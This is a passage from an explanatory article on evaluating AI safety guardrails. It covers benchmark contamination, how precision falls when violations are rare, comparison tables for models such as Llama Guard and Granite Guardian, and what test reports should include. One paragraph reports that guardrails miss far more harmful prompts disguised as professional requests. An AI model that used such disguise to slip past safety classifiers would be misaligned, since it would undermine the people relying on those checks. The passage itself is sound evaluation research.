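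The main alternative is to train a guardrail on the operator's own rules. On PAMBench, a filter that Fatehkia and colleagues trained this way had a lower average error than guardrails that read the policy, and ran 5 to 100 times faster. Its average agreement with human ratings was 0.624, almost the same as people's agreement with each other (0.630). The comparison favours the filter because it had trained on examples for the four rules in the test. An operator with a stable policy would use it the same way, but one who rewrites a rule every week would have to keep retraining it.

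### When the test is already public

LPG-4B's score of 96.9 shows why a high score on a published test can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained it partly on GuardSet-X and kept a separate portion for testing. Even with no test texts in its training data, the guardrail could have learned the rules, patterns in the generator's output and the typical wording of the permitted texts, which would raise its score.

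LPG-4B beat the better DynaGuard model by 17 points on GuardSet-X. Its lead was two points on a modified version of DynaBench, the original of which both models had trained on. On PolicyGuardBench, which LPG-4B hadn't trained on, it scored 77.9 to DynaGuard-4B's 77.0. Most of LPG-4B's advantage on GuardSet-X therefore probably came from training on that dataset.

Young (2025) reports in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that Qwen3Guard-8B had an overall accuracy of 85.3%, with 91.0% on prompts from published datasets and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts were probably harder as well as unfamiliar, because most were disguised as legitimate professional requests and guardrails generally do worse on deliberately disguised inputs.

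A tester who keeps some of the examples private can tell whether a guardrail scores well because the examples are easy or because they were in its training data. The private and published examples should be about equally hard, since they were written from the same rules with the same method. If later guardrails improve on the published set but not on the private one, their developers have probably trained them on the published examples or very similar ones.

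### From a balanced test to real traffic

Precision falls when violations are rare. The guardrail in the self-harm example at the beginning had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gave it a precision of 89% on a balanced set. If 1% of a platform's texts are violations, then among 10,000 texts the same guardrail flags 80 of the 100 violations and 990 of the 9,900 permitted texts, so its precision is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%.

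Moderators reviewing the flagged texts would then read about 12 harmless ones for each violation. To raise precision to 50% without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

The ranking of guardrails can change too. The table applies the same calculation to five guardrails' average results on Instagram's rules.

| Guardrail | F1 in the test | Forbidden texts flagged | Permitted texts flagged | Precision if 1% of texts are forbidden |
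|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.769 | 76.8% | 21.1% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.763 | 85.5% | 37.9% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 0.716 | 85.4% | 52.7% | 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 0.679 | 63.9% | 22.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.294 | 20.0% | 1.5% | 11.9% |

Llama Guard 1 has by far the lowest F1 and the highest precision. It misses four in five violations, so few platforms would want it as their only guardrail. But a platform that removes posts without human review might reasonably prefer it to a guardrail that flags half of all permitted texts.

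This also weakens Kang and colleagues' conclusion that smaller guardrails can match larger ones. The small Granite Guardian has a higher average F1 across domains than the larger one, 0.774 to 0.749. On Instagram, at least, it scores higher because it flags many more texts, both forbidden and permitted, and the larger model is better at distinguishing the two. The other small model in their comparison, Llama Guard 3 (1B), also scores higher than its larger counterpart, 0.485 to 0.423, but it flags permitted texts as often as forbidden ones under both Instagram's and the International Baccalaureate's rules.

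The last column would overstate a platform's workload, because most of the permitted texts in the test are close copies of violations.

### What to publish with a score

A useful report gives counts as well as percentages, and keeps close counterparts apart from ordinary texts. For the rule about home addresses, it might contain these invented results:

| Texts | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
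| Violations | 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| Permitted texts close to the rule | 12 of 100 | 7% to 20% |
| Ordinary permitted posts | 5 of 1,000 | 0.2% to 1.2% |

If 1% of posts broke this rule, precision would be about 59% using the false-positive rate for ordinary posts and less than 6% using the rate for close counterparts. The first estimate is better but still rough, because the uncertainty in the ordinary-post rate alone allows a precision from about 38% to 77%. An operator who needs a firmer number would need to test more ordinary posts, which are easy to collect.

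The report should also state which version of the policy the tester used, whether the guardrail was given the rule, and whether it received a post, a request or a whole conversation. Without these details, a reader can't tell a weak guardrail from one that was applying a different policy. The report should include the flagging threshold and how the tester chose it, the results for each severity level, the names of the generators, and the share of labels in a random sample that people found to be wrong.

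F1 needs to be defined explicitly because the score depends on which classes it covers. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), one guardrail scores 0.852 on a set of texts when F1 covers only the unsafe class and 0.866 on the same texts when it averages the safe and unsafe classes. That difference is about as large as the gap between some competing guardrails. The paper also reports 95% Wilson intervals for the results on its confirmation set, where every group has fewer than 1,000 examples, and reruns its whole check for overlap between training and test data.

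Finally, the tester should publish the guardrail's verdict on every text that is safe to release. Others can then recalculate the scores after correcting a label, dropping a rule their policy doesn't have, or changing the share of violations to match their platform.
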